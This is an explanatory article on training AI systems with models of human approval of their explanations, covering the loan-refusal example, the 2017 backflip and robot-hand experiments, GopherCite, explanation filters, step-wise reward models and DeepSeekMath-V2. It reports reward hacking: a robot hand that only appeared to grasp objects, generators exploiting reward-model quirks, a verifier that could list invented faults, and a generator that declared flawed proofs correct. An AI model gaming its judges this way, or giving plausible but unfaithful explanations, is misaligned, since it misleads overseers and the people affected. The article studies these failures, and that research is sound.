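# Training AI systems on predicted human approval of their explanations

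## Why train on judgements instead of rules

Training on predicted human approval is a way to get a model to meet a standard that nobody can state in full. People judge whether each sample of the model's output is good enough, and a second model learns to predict their verdicts. Developers then use these predictions, which take little compute, to pick the best of the new outputs or to train the first model further. Companies use the method widely for chatbots, where the standard is something like "a helpful answer". It also applies to explanations, arguments and proofs, but these are harder because a wrong explanation can still fully convince a reader.

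Adequacy is a vague standard that people can apply to a particular explanation but cannot write out as a complete rule. A developer might require that an explanation of a refused loan stay under a hundred words, contain at least one fact about the application and avoid repeating the decision. "The application arrived on a Tuesday" would pass, and some good explanations would fail. A model trained against this rule will tend to produce useless explanations that pass. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about robots. It is not clear how to write a formula that uses a robot's sensor readings to score how well it scrambles an egg, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone wanted.

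European data protection law contains a standard of this kind. When a fully automated system makes a significant decision about someone, such as refusing a loan, that person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation must set out the procedure and principles actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, and that neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step would be enough. The ruling excludes some bad explanations but gives no rule for identifying good ones. Months later, Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, found that legal and policy experts still disagreed about how to interpret the law's wording.

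The method builds on people's ability to read one explanation of one decision and accept or reject it. A judge reads an output and decides whether it meets the standard. The recorded verdict is called a judgement label, and it can be an accept or reject, a rating, or a preference between two outputs. An approval model learns from many such labels to predict the verdict on outputs that no judge has seen. Developers usually call the approval model a reward model when they use its predictions to train the generator, which is the model that writes the explanations.

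Training takes far too many attempts for judges to grade everything the generator writes. People could instead write good explanations and train the generator to imitate them. This works where people can produce such explanations themselves, but nobody can write out why a particular neural network refused a particular loan.

### The target property, the verdict and the score

This method involves three things that are easy to confuse. The target property is what the developers wanted the judges to check. The verdict is what a judge decides. The approval score is the approval model's numerical prediction of the verdict.

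For example, a nurse with a steady salary and small debts applies for a car loan, and the bank's scoring model rejects her because she moved house four months ago. Recent movers in the bank's records missed more payments. The model would have approved the same application if she had lived at one address for two years. The bank wants explanations that report the real cause of a refusal, which is the target property here. The judge is a hired reader who sees the application and the refusal, but not the workings of the scoring model.

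The generator produces two explanations for why a nurse was refused a loan. The true one, a change of address, looks to the reader like a clerical error, while the false one is what people expect to hear from a bank. The scores below are illustrative, but an approval model trained on labels like these would learn to rank the false explanation above the true one.

| Explanation | Target property: the real cause? | Judge's verdict | Approval score |
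|---|---|---|---|
| "You have lived at your current address for only four months." | Yes | Reject | 0.15 |
| "The repayments would take too large a share of your income." | No | Accept | 0.90 |

The approval model predicted both verdicts correctly, but the verdicts don't match the target property. Ten times as many labels from the same readers would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong ordering, and a generator trained on its score will learn to write about income.

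A different fault occurs when the approval model's score doesn't match the verdict a reader would give. If most of the explanations that readers accepted happened to contain a percentage, the model may give a high score to a new explanation that contains one, even if any reader would reject it. More labels do help with this fault, because a judge can reject the explanation and the model can then retrain on that rejection.

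The nurse is fictional, but her case resembles the Austrian one. A mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. Yet the information the credit agency gave her about that assessment showed that her credit was very good. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Vienna court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information was false. It visibly contradicted the refusal, but a false explanation consistent with the refusal would have been much harder to catch.

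### Correctness, faithfulness and plausibility

How useful a verdict is depends on the target property, and a "good" explanation can mean one that is correct, faithful or plausible. An explanation is correct if the answer and the reasons for it are right. For example, "17 is prime because none of 2, 3 and 4 divides it" is correct, whoever wrote it. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the model's answer, as the line about the nurse's address does. It is plausible to the degree that it convinces its reader, as the line about her income does.

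The definitions of faithfulness and plausibility follow Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers kept confusing the two. Correctness is just as easy to confuse with them, and *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against confusing a faithful explanation with the right argument for the task. For example, a model that answers "prime" for every odd number would be right about 17. A faithful explanation of its answer would be "17 is odd", which is a bad argument. The textbook argument about divisors would be correct and plausible, but it would not describe how the model reached its answer.

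Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Human verdicts on explanations therefore measure plausibility, and nobody can collect faithfulness labels by asking readers. The two also argue that training a generator on explanations written by people makes its explanations more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful.

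This seems right for a judge who only reads, but it is too strong for one who can do more. Someone who could rerun the bank's scoring model with a different address would soon find out what drove the refusal. The argument also doesn't apply to correctness, because a reader who knows enough arithmetic can check the claim about 17 without knowing anything about the model that wrote it.

Measuring whether explanations help people does not show whether they reflect how the system works either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words its answer is supposedly based on. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they trust the right answers more often and do better at their task. But the highlights have no connection to how the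 system reached its answer.

They also consider a court that relies on a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of that prediction. They write that the worst case there may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still treats faithfulness and plausibility as separate dimensions, and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps users achieve their goals. Sun also warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model and hide the ways it fails.

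### The backflip and the robot hand

In 2017, researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind established the method for modern neural networks by using human judgements to train them to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. The experiment did not involve explanations.

A robot starts by moving at random. Every so often a judge sees two clips of its movements, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie, or marks the pair as impossible to compare. The approval model gives each moment of a clip a score. If R1 and R2 are the total scores of the two clips, the predicted chance that the judge prefers clip 1 is

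P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

Two clips with equal total scores each have a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead raises the leading clip's chance to about 88 per cent. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for slips by assuming that a judge answers at random one time in ten, which caps the prediction at 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. The robot learns by trial and error to collect a high score, and its new movements supply new clips for the judges. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of marks because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when grading them.

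OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The researchers used about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make, to teach a simulated robot called Hopper to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. An approval model trained on those comparisons guided the robot through about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip. The example covers a single trick, and the researchers were the judges, so it is more an illustration of the idea than a measurement.

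The better evidence comes from tasks that already had a true score, which the researchers hid from the learning system and used only to check the results. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true score. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. In Qbert the system never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Judgements that differ from the official score can evidently help as well as harm, since in the racing game Enduro the system did better than one trained on the game's own score. Random play rarely overtakes another car, so the game's score provided little feedback, whereas the judges tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

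Both faults in the loan example appeared in this work. In one test on the game Pong, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. The labels came from the game's true score and not from people, so the verdicts were right, but the approval score still became inaccurate as the system's behaviour moved away from what the early clips had shown. The researchers concluded that judging has to continue throughout training.

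In the robot hand example, by contrast, the judges' verdicts themselves were wrong. The hand was supposed to grasp an object while judges watched through a camera. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. An approval model that predicted the verdicts perfectly would have rewarded the hand for this. The example appears in OpenAI's post but not in the paper. The post gives no figures on how often this happened or how many judges were fooled, so it shows only that the failure is possible. To address it, the researchers added thick white lines to the picture so that people could estimate depth.

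OpenAI later extended the method from robots to text. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people compared pairs of summaries, and researchers trained a reward model on their choices, then used its scores to train the model that wrote the summaries. Other researchers have since used predicted approval to filter explanations written by GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. Readers of an explanation often can't check whether it is right, like the judges who saw the robot hand only through a camera. Researchers hold three main views on what to do about this. Some think approval is a sound target as long as the judges can check the work themselves. Others would train explanations on tests of whether they match the model's behaviour, instead of on readers' approval. Still others would keep approval as the target but make explanations easier to judge accurately, as the white lines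 did for the robot hand.

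## How an approval model for explanations is built

To build an approval model for explanations, developers choose a question to ask judges, sample explanations, collect the judges' verdicts on them and fit a model to predict those verdicts. They then test the model on new verdicts, ideally from judges who did not contribute to the training data, and use its score.

The many existing formulas for measuring how good an explanation is are poor substitutes for human judges, though they would be cheaper. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports an attempt to use combinations of automatic measures to predict people's ratings of counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the answer, such as "with two years at this address, you would have got the loan". Even with the most successful type of model, the best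 combination accounted for a third of the variation in the ratings and the average one for about 7 per cent.

### The question put to the judges

The question judges are asked may not capture the property the developers care about. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, ran into this problem with GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Judges decided whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was "supported", meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The second question is closer to plausibility as defined earlier, because it asks whether the reader is convinced. Judges had instructions to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false.

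On questions people had typed into Google, judges rated 80 per cent of GopherCite's answers as both plausible and supported, close to the 83.5 per cent for reference answers chosen by people. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular falsehoods, the figure was 59.3 per cent. But when judges compared the same TruthfulQA answers with lists of correct and incorrect ones, they rated only 22.4 per cent as truthful. Gopher, the model underneath GopherCite, scored 31.0 per cent without quotations, although more of its answers were uninformative.

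When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Judges accepted both answers, though their comments suggest they knew that such claims weren't literally true. Menick and colleagues attribute these errors partly to training data that contained no such cases and partly to the format of supporting answers with quotes. Hardly any web page denies that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so GopherCite can find a quote to support the false answer but not the true one.

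Neither question was about why GopherCite gave its answer. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method does nothing to ensure that the quotation reflects the model's reason for making a claim.

### Five explanations and three judges

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) built an early and well-documented approval model for written explanations, described in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*. They took questions from two standard test sets. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as what applying for a job results in (the right answer is "being employed"). SNLI has pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

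The researchers showed GPT-3 between 8 and 24 solved examples with explanations they had written themselves. They then gave it a new question with the correct answer and had it write the explanation. For the job question, it wrote that applying "can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome". This adds almost nothing to the question and answer, but two of three judges preferred it to a longer explanation written by a person.

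In pilot studies, the researchers found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer. They therefore gave GPT-3 the correct answer to explain, instead of letting it choose one, and told the judges to assume that answer was right. They also hid the other options from the judges.

For each question, GPT-3 wrote five explanations, one by always choosing the most likely next word and four by choosing words with some randomness. Three judges then marked each explanation as acceptable or not. Judges earned $0.20 for each batch of five, which took them less than 40 seconds, so the roughly 19,000 judgments for each task cost about $750 before fees.

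On CommonsenseQA, all three judges accepted 46.3 per cent of the explanations made from the most likely words, but only 25.1 per cent of the more random ones. For 79.5 per cent of the questions, all three accepted at least one of the five explanations. The corresponding figures for SNLI were 31.5, 11.3 and 51.2 per cent. GPT-3 could often write an acceptable explanation but needed help identifying it, so the approval model was used to select one.

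### The two losses

A loss measures how far an approval model's prediction missed the label, and training reduces the average loss over all the labels. For accept or reject labels, developers normally use the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[v · log(p) + (1 − v) · log(1 − p)]

The label v is 1 if the judge accepts the explanation and 0 if the judge rejects it, and p is the model's predicted probability of acceptance. The loss is −log(p) for an accepted explanation and −log(1 − p) for a rejected one, where log is the natural logarithm. A prediction of 0.9 therefore gives a loss of 0.11 if the judge accepts and 2.30 if the judge rejects, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

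Wiegreffe and colleagues used this loss to train a filter from T0, a language model with three billion parameters. Its input was the question, the answer and the explanation, followed by the words "Is this explanation good or bad?" Each explanation had verdicts from three judges. The researchers labeled an explanation acceptable in training if at least two judges had accepted it, and in testing only if all three had.

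When judges compare two explanations instead, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry loss, which *RewardExplainer* (2026) gives in this form:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

For explanations, x is the question together with the answer to explain, y⁺ is the explanation the judge preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and r is the approval score the model gives to each explanation. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns the difference between the scores into a probability. This is the formula from the backflip experiment in another form, because exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)) equals σ(R1 − R2). The loss is 0.13 if the preferred explanation scores 2 points more than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points less.

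Comparisons show which explanation is better but not whether either is good enough. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every explanation of the same answer doesn't change it. A model trained only on comparisons can therefore rank two terrible explanations correctly without indicating that both are terrible. This is a problem if the score is used to decide whether to show users an explanation at all.

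Menick and colleagues used both kinds of label. Their judges compared 33,242 pairs of answers and marked whether each answer was plausible and supported. The researchers trained the approval model on the average of a comparison loss and an accept/reject loss, and they treated a tie as a 50 per cent chance of each answer being preferred. They gave the model the quotation but not the full web page, to match what the judges had seen.

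### How well the filter chose

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested their filter on 250 questions per task that they had not used in training. For each question, the filter picked the highest-scoring of the five explanations (best-of-n selection with n = 5). A pick counted as a success only if all three judges had accepted it.

| How the explanation was picked | Success on CommonsenseQA | Success on SNLI |
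|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| By a filter that saw only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| By GPT-3's own probabilities | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| By the full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Perfectly | 82.0% | 52.4% |

Even always picking the best explanation would score well below 100 per cent, because some questions had no explanation that all three judges accepted. The 82.0 per cent ceiling for CommonsenseQA applies to the 250 test questions, while the 79.5 per cent mentioned earlier covers all 1,241 labelled questions.

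The full filter beat GPT-3's own probabilities on CommonsenseQA by about 20 questions out of 250, which closed only about a quarter of the gap between those probabilities and perfect selection. Using three judges per explanation made little difference to training, since a version trained on one randomly chosen verdict per explanation, and so on a third of the labels, still reached 57.4 per cent.

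An approval model may learn the quirks of the people who labelled its training data instead of standards that judges share. To check for this, the researchers had a new group of judges label the SNLI test questions. The filter's success rate fell from 38.7 to 35.0 per cent, but the new judges also agreed unanimously on a good explanation for fewer questions, so a perfect filter would have scored 46.4 per cent instead of 52.4. Relative to that maximum, the filter did about as well with both groups. This evidence is reassuring but narrow, because there were only seven new judges and they came from the same crowdsourcing platform as the first group. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that their judges came mainly from Western, English-speaking countries and that other groups may judge explanations quite differently.

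### What the filter learned

A filter given only the explanation cannot detect whether it fits the question, but it can detect whether the text is grammatical, fluent or generally true. On CommonsenseQA, such a filter still achieved more than half of the full filter's improvement over random selection, and on SNLI it achieved two thirds. Wiegreffe and colleagues suspect that shallow features of this kind influence what people find acceptable.

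Judges also assessed individual qualities of the explanations, and each quality was compared with acceptance using a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Grammar had the highest correlation, at 0.31. Support for the answer had a correlation of 0.22 and factual accuracy 0.17. Whether the explanation contained any new information had almost no relationship with acceptance, at 0.05.

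That last figure probably understates how much people value new information, without which an explanation only repeats the question and answer. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of similar explanations and found that new information was by far the best predictor of the overall rating. One likely reason for the difference is that Wiegreffe and colleagues calculated their correlations on a mixture of sources, including human-written explanations that also argued against the wrong options. These contained plenty of new information, but the judges couldn't see the options under discussion and often thought there was too much of it. When the filter replaced GPT-3's default explanation with another, the replacement usually contained more new information.

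Length is another surface feature that judges reward. Forecasting tournaments are useful for studying this because events eventually show which forecasts were accurate. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the written reasons people gave for geopolitical forecasts. Human ratings of these reasons had a correlation of 0.62 with a measure of their length, but only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. The researchers also had a language model check each text for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as the use of past statistics, and weighted the patterns by how well they predicted accuracy. The resulting score had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy on the same forecasts. That correlation is still weak, and on a second dataset human ratings predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts about as well as the score did.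 But the result shows that a model can learn something from explanations that human readers miss, if its training labels come from outcomes instead of approval.

The judges in the GPT-3 study also disagreed with one another often. Researchers commonly measure this with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On CommonsenseQA, two judges of the same explanation disagreed about 33 per cent of the time. If the same verdicts had been assigned at random, the judges would have disagreed about 50 per cent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.33/0.50, or 0.34. Wiegreffe and colleagues report 0.39 for SNLI, but their counts of verdicts give about 0.50, and their appendix reports roughly the same figure as the counts.

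These values are low compared with the average of 0.80 that *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports on a related measure, Cohen's kappa, for people who judged whether answers were accurate. Low agreement limits how accurate an approval model can be, because the explanation contains no information about which judge will read it. It also leaves open whether the judges would keep their verdicts after more thought.

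### Explaining answers that GPT-3 did not choose

The study's most serious finding, reported in an appendix, is that GPT-3 got 50.8 per cent of CommonsenseQA right when Wiegreffe and colleagues had it answer the questions itself. So for nearly half the questions, it had explained a correct answer that it would not have given on its own.

Judges rated the explanations of unchosen answers lower than the others for factual accuracy and for how well they supported the answer, but found them just as acceptable overall. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average acceptability was 0.5 in both groups.

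GPT-3 did not arrive at the answers it explained, so its explanations could not report how it had reached them. The judges' approval therefore contained no information about faithfulness, and neither did the output of a filter trained to predict that approval. Wiegreffe and colleagues write that they "do not condone" using such explanations in real-world applications until researchers understand the problem better. The same problem arises with any generator, including models newer than GPT-3, if the judges only read what it writes.

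### Filtering and training

Filtering is the simplest use of an approval score because it leaves the generator unchanged. Judges accepted 50.4 per cent of GopherCite's first answers to questions from Google users as plausible and supported. The share rose to 80.0 per cent when GopherCite wrote 64 answers to each question and the approval model picked one.

Developers can also use the score to train the generator through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method from the backflip experiment. To stop the generator from producing the same high-scoring answer every time, Menick and colleagues penalised it for moving too far from the original model. This training raised acceptance of GopherCite's first answers from 50.4 to 60.9 per cent.

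Combining the two methods did not always help. On the Google questions, the trained generator with filtering reached 74.8 per cent, less than filtering alone. Menick and colleagues suggest that training had made the answers more alike, which left the filter with less to choose from. On questions that called for longer explanations, the combination scored highest, at 66.9 per cent compared with 57.9 for filtering alone. Each test had only about 120 questions, so these differences could partly be luck.

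### Declining to explain

A system can also use the score to decide when not to answer. Menick and colleagues had GopherCite reply "I don't know" whenever its best answer scored below a threshold. When it attempted 70 per cent of the questions, judges accepted more than 90 per cent of its answers to the Google questions and more than 80 per cent of its longer explanations.

In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to predictions. They argue that a model should withhold a prediction it can't explain well, even when it is confident the prediction is right. Their system, REX, gives each explanation a quality score. If the score is below a threshold, REX withholds both the prediction and the explanation and leaves the case to a person. Developers can set the threshold based on how many cases people have time to handle or on the share of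 poor explanations in the training data.

The explanations in this work are lists of numbers that show how much each input feature raised or lowered the prediction. REX learns from these numbers, people's verdicts and two automatic measurements. One estimates faithfulness from how the prediction changes when features are changed, and the other checks whether repeated runs of the explanation method give similar results. Judges can also flag individual features that seem wrong. REX uses these flags to create extra training examples by slightly altering the numbers that should not affect the verdict.

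The researchers tested REX with real judges on a model that estimates the chance that a football shot becomes a goal. They recruited 175 people who watched and played football, and collected five ratings for each of 1,050 predictions. The judges saw the positions of the players, the predicted chance of a goal and an explanation based on features such as the distance to the goal. They rated how consistent the explanation was with the one they would have given. The researchers counted explanations with an average rating below 3 out of 5 as low quality. They dropped careless judges and explanations on which the judges strongly disagreed, which left 718 explanations.

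They compared REX with four other ways of deciding what to reject. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| What the method relies on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| REX: verdicts, feature flags and automatic measurements | 0.64 |
| An adapted version of PASTA, an earlier model of human ratings | 0.53 |
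| How unusual the explanation is | 0.49 |
| How confident the prediction is | 0.46 |
| How unusual the case is | 0.39 |

Confidence was useless for predicting which explanations people would dislike, so a system that declines only when it is unsure will still show people many of them. REX did better than the alternatives, but a score of 0.64 means it ranks the bad explanation above the good one in more than a third of such pairs, even with the cases that most divided the judges removed. REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99 on five other datasets, but those used fixed rules to simulate a judge, and real people were harder to predict than most of these rules.

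The question put to judges again determines what the score means. Asking whether an explanation matches their own measures plausibility, so a faithful explanation of a model with odd reasoning will tend to score badly. This may do less harm when the score is used to decide whether a system should decline to rule on a case than when it is used to train a generator. In the loan example, a system that declined would pass the nurse's case to a person, who might reconsider it, whereas a generator trained on the same verdicts would leave the loan refusal in place.

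### Language models as judges

Human verdicts are slow and costly to collect in large numbers, so researchers have tried using language models as judges instead. Brassard and colleagues tested this on 3,500 explanations for commonsense questions, with ratings from five people on each of eight criteria. The best model, GPT-4o, had an average correlation of 0.72 with the majority of the human judges. The highest correlation for any model varied by criterion, from 0.54 on whether an explanation contained unnecessary information to 0.93 on whether it showed the difference between the possible answers.

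Brassard and colleagues also tried adding a model to a small panel of people. The verdicts of two people and a model had a correlation of 0.83 with those of the full panel of five, while the verdicts of three people reached 0.89. Once a panel had three people, adding a model made no difference or slightly worsened the result. The researchers recommend using models during development and for filtering, but having people do the final evaluation.

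GPT-4o dates from 2024, but later studies have not clearly supported replacing human raters either. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the output of five common explanation methods. They found a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings but don't treat the model's ratings as a direct substitute. One of their eight criteria was faithfulness, and a model that judges this by reading has the same problem as a person who does.

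How closely language models agree with people about an explanation seems to depend heavily on what they are judging. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared their judgments on only 24 explanations of software failures. The models closely matched people on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a repair, but less well on whether it was brief enough, which the people also disagreed about. Agreement was weaker on legal reasoning. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) reports at most fair agreement between language models and a legal expert on 30 documents from the European Court of Human Rights. The models also often disagreed with one another about the same document.

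*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared how 14 language models and 216 people rated explanations of film recommendations. The models ranked the explanations in a moderately similar order to the people but often gave them different scores. This makes the models more useful for picking the best of several explanations than for deciding whether an explanation clears a fixed threshold. None of the 14 was among the strongest models available by then, so better ones may come closer to human ratings. Even those could miss false statements, which neither the people nor the models reliably noticed, so Wardatzky and colleagues recommend checking the facts separately.

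## The view that approval is a sound target when judges can check the work

Checking work is often much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but they can confirm in a minute that 83 and 97 do. The case for training on approval depends on this difference. If judges can tell good work from bad, even work they couldn't have done themselves, a model that predicts their verdicts also predicts quality. A generator trained on those predictions could become better at the task than its judges.

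Written mathematical proof is the best example. Each line either follows from what came before or doesn't, whoever wrote it, so a reader who knows enough mathematics can check the proof from the page alone. "Rigorous and complete" is still a vague standard, because no rule sets how much detail a step needs. A proof for schoolchildren has to justify steps that a researcher would skip. Experts nevertheless apply the standard regularly in exams, competitions and journals.

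Programs such as Lean can check a proof mechanically, but only if it is written in a formal language. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) described automatic translation into such languages as brittle and pointed out that most mathematics is taught and published in ordinary prose. They chose instead to predict the marks experts would give.

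### Marking every step

A right answer can come from wrong reasoning, as with the model that called 17 prime because it is odd. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a model to avoid such mistakes. Outcome supervision uses only the final answer, while process supervision uses feedback on the individual steps.

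The researchers, who worked at DeepMind, used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Judges saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. The researchers counted every step before it as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model to predict, after each step, whether the solution was still correct. They also trained an outcome reward model, without judges, to predict at each step whether the final answer would be right.

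The generator wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and either a vote among them or a reward model selected the one that counted. The last column gives the share of solutions with a correct final answer in which judges found a wrong step.

| Generator's training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
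| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but far more of those right answers had faulty reasoning behind them. Both reward models sharply reduced these hidden mistakes. Surprisingly, the outcome reward model did about as well as the process reward model, although it was trained without any step labels from judges. Its predictions even agreed more closely with the judges' step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. This may be because a wrong step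 in school arithmetic seldom leads to a right answer, so detecting wrong steps was a good way to predict the outcome. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

The small differences in the last column mean little, because the judges often disagreed about steps. The 3.4 per cent figure would be zero if it counted only mistakes that both judges saw, and 6.8 per cent if it counted mistakes that either saw.

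Lightman and colleagues developed the method further in 2023, and *PRO-Step* (2026) credits them with showing that checking steps separately improves mathematical reasoning. A model of this kind gives each step a probability of being correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies these to score the whole solution:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

Multiplying the step probabilities gives a score of about 0.60 for ten steps at 0.95 each, and a score no higher than 0.1 if any step is at 0.1. This suits proofs, where one broken step can invalidate everything that depends on it.

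Step labels are expensive, so later researchers generated them automatically, for example by continuing a solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reached the right answer. Reward models trained on these labels have had mixed success. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that step-level reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in the standard training sets, and do worse than language models that criticise each step in words. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a generator trained directly on the reward model's scores can exploit its quirks without reasoning any better.

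### DeepSeekMath-V2

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that trains on written criticism of whole proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with 17,503 competition problems that call for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them on a three-point scale:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof with every step justified
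- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

The researchers then trained a verifier, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults it finds and gives a score. It does this without a reference solution. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier's reward is

R_format · R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

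R_format is 1 if the output contains both an analysis and a score in the required layout, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 receives half the reward.

This reward has a loophole. The verifier can earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and listing faults that don't exist. To close it, experts also scored the verifier's analyses on whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these verdicts, and multiplied its score into the verifier's reward:

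R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But those quality scores came from the meta-verifier itself, so new marking by experts would have been stronger evidence.

Next, the researchers trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier scores highly. When they asked it to assess its own proof as well, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded it for an accurate self-assessment too:

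R = R_format · (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z), where R_Z = R_score(s′, s) · R_meta(Z)

In this formula, R_Y and s are both the verifier's score for the proof. Z is the generator's written assessment of its own proof, and s′ is the score it gives that proof. The table shows the highest reward available in each case, assuming the right layout and a perfect meta-verification score.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Highest reward |
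|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator earns a higher reward for admitting that its proof is flawed than for claiming it is correct, and a higher one still for fixing the flaw. This holds only when the verifier detects the flaw. If the verifier accepts a wrong proof, the generator earns the full reward by also calling it correct.

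As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues eventually automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a new proof.
2. Where an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times. The analysis stands if a majority of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score any analysis gave, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis turns up a genuine fault, the label is 1. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

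The procedure also relies on checking being easier than producing, since it is easier to confirm a fault that someone has pointed out than to find it. It completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figures.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. It also solved four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. To get these results, the model started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

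This paper is the best evidence that approval can be a sound target, because human experts marked the final proofs. The proofs for the problems they counted as fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the generator usually identified real faults in its own work. But there were only 24 problems, all with known solutions, and the paper does not report how often the verifier accepts a wrong proof.

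### How closely graders match experts

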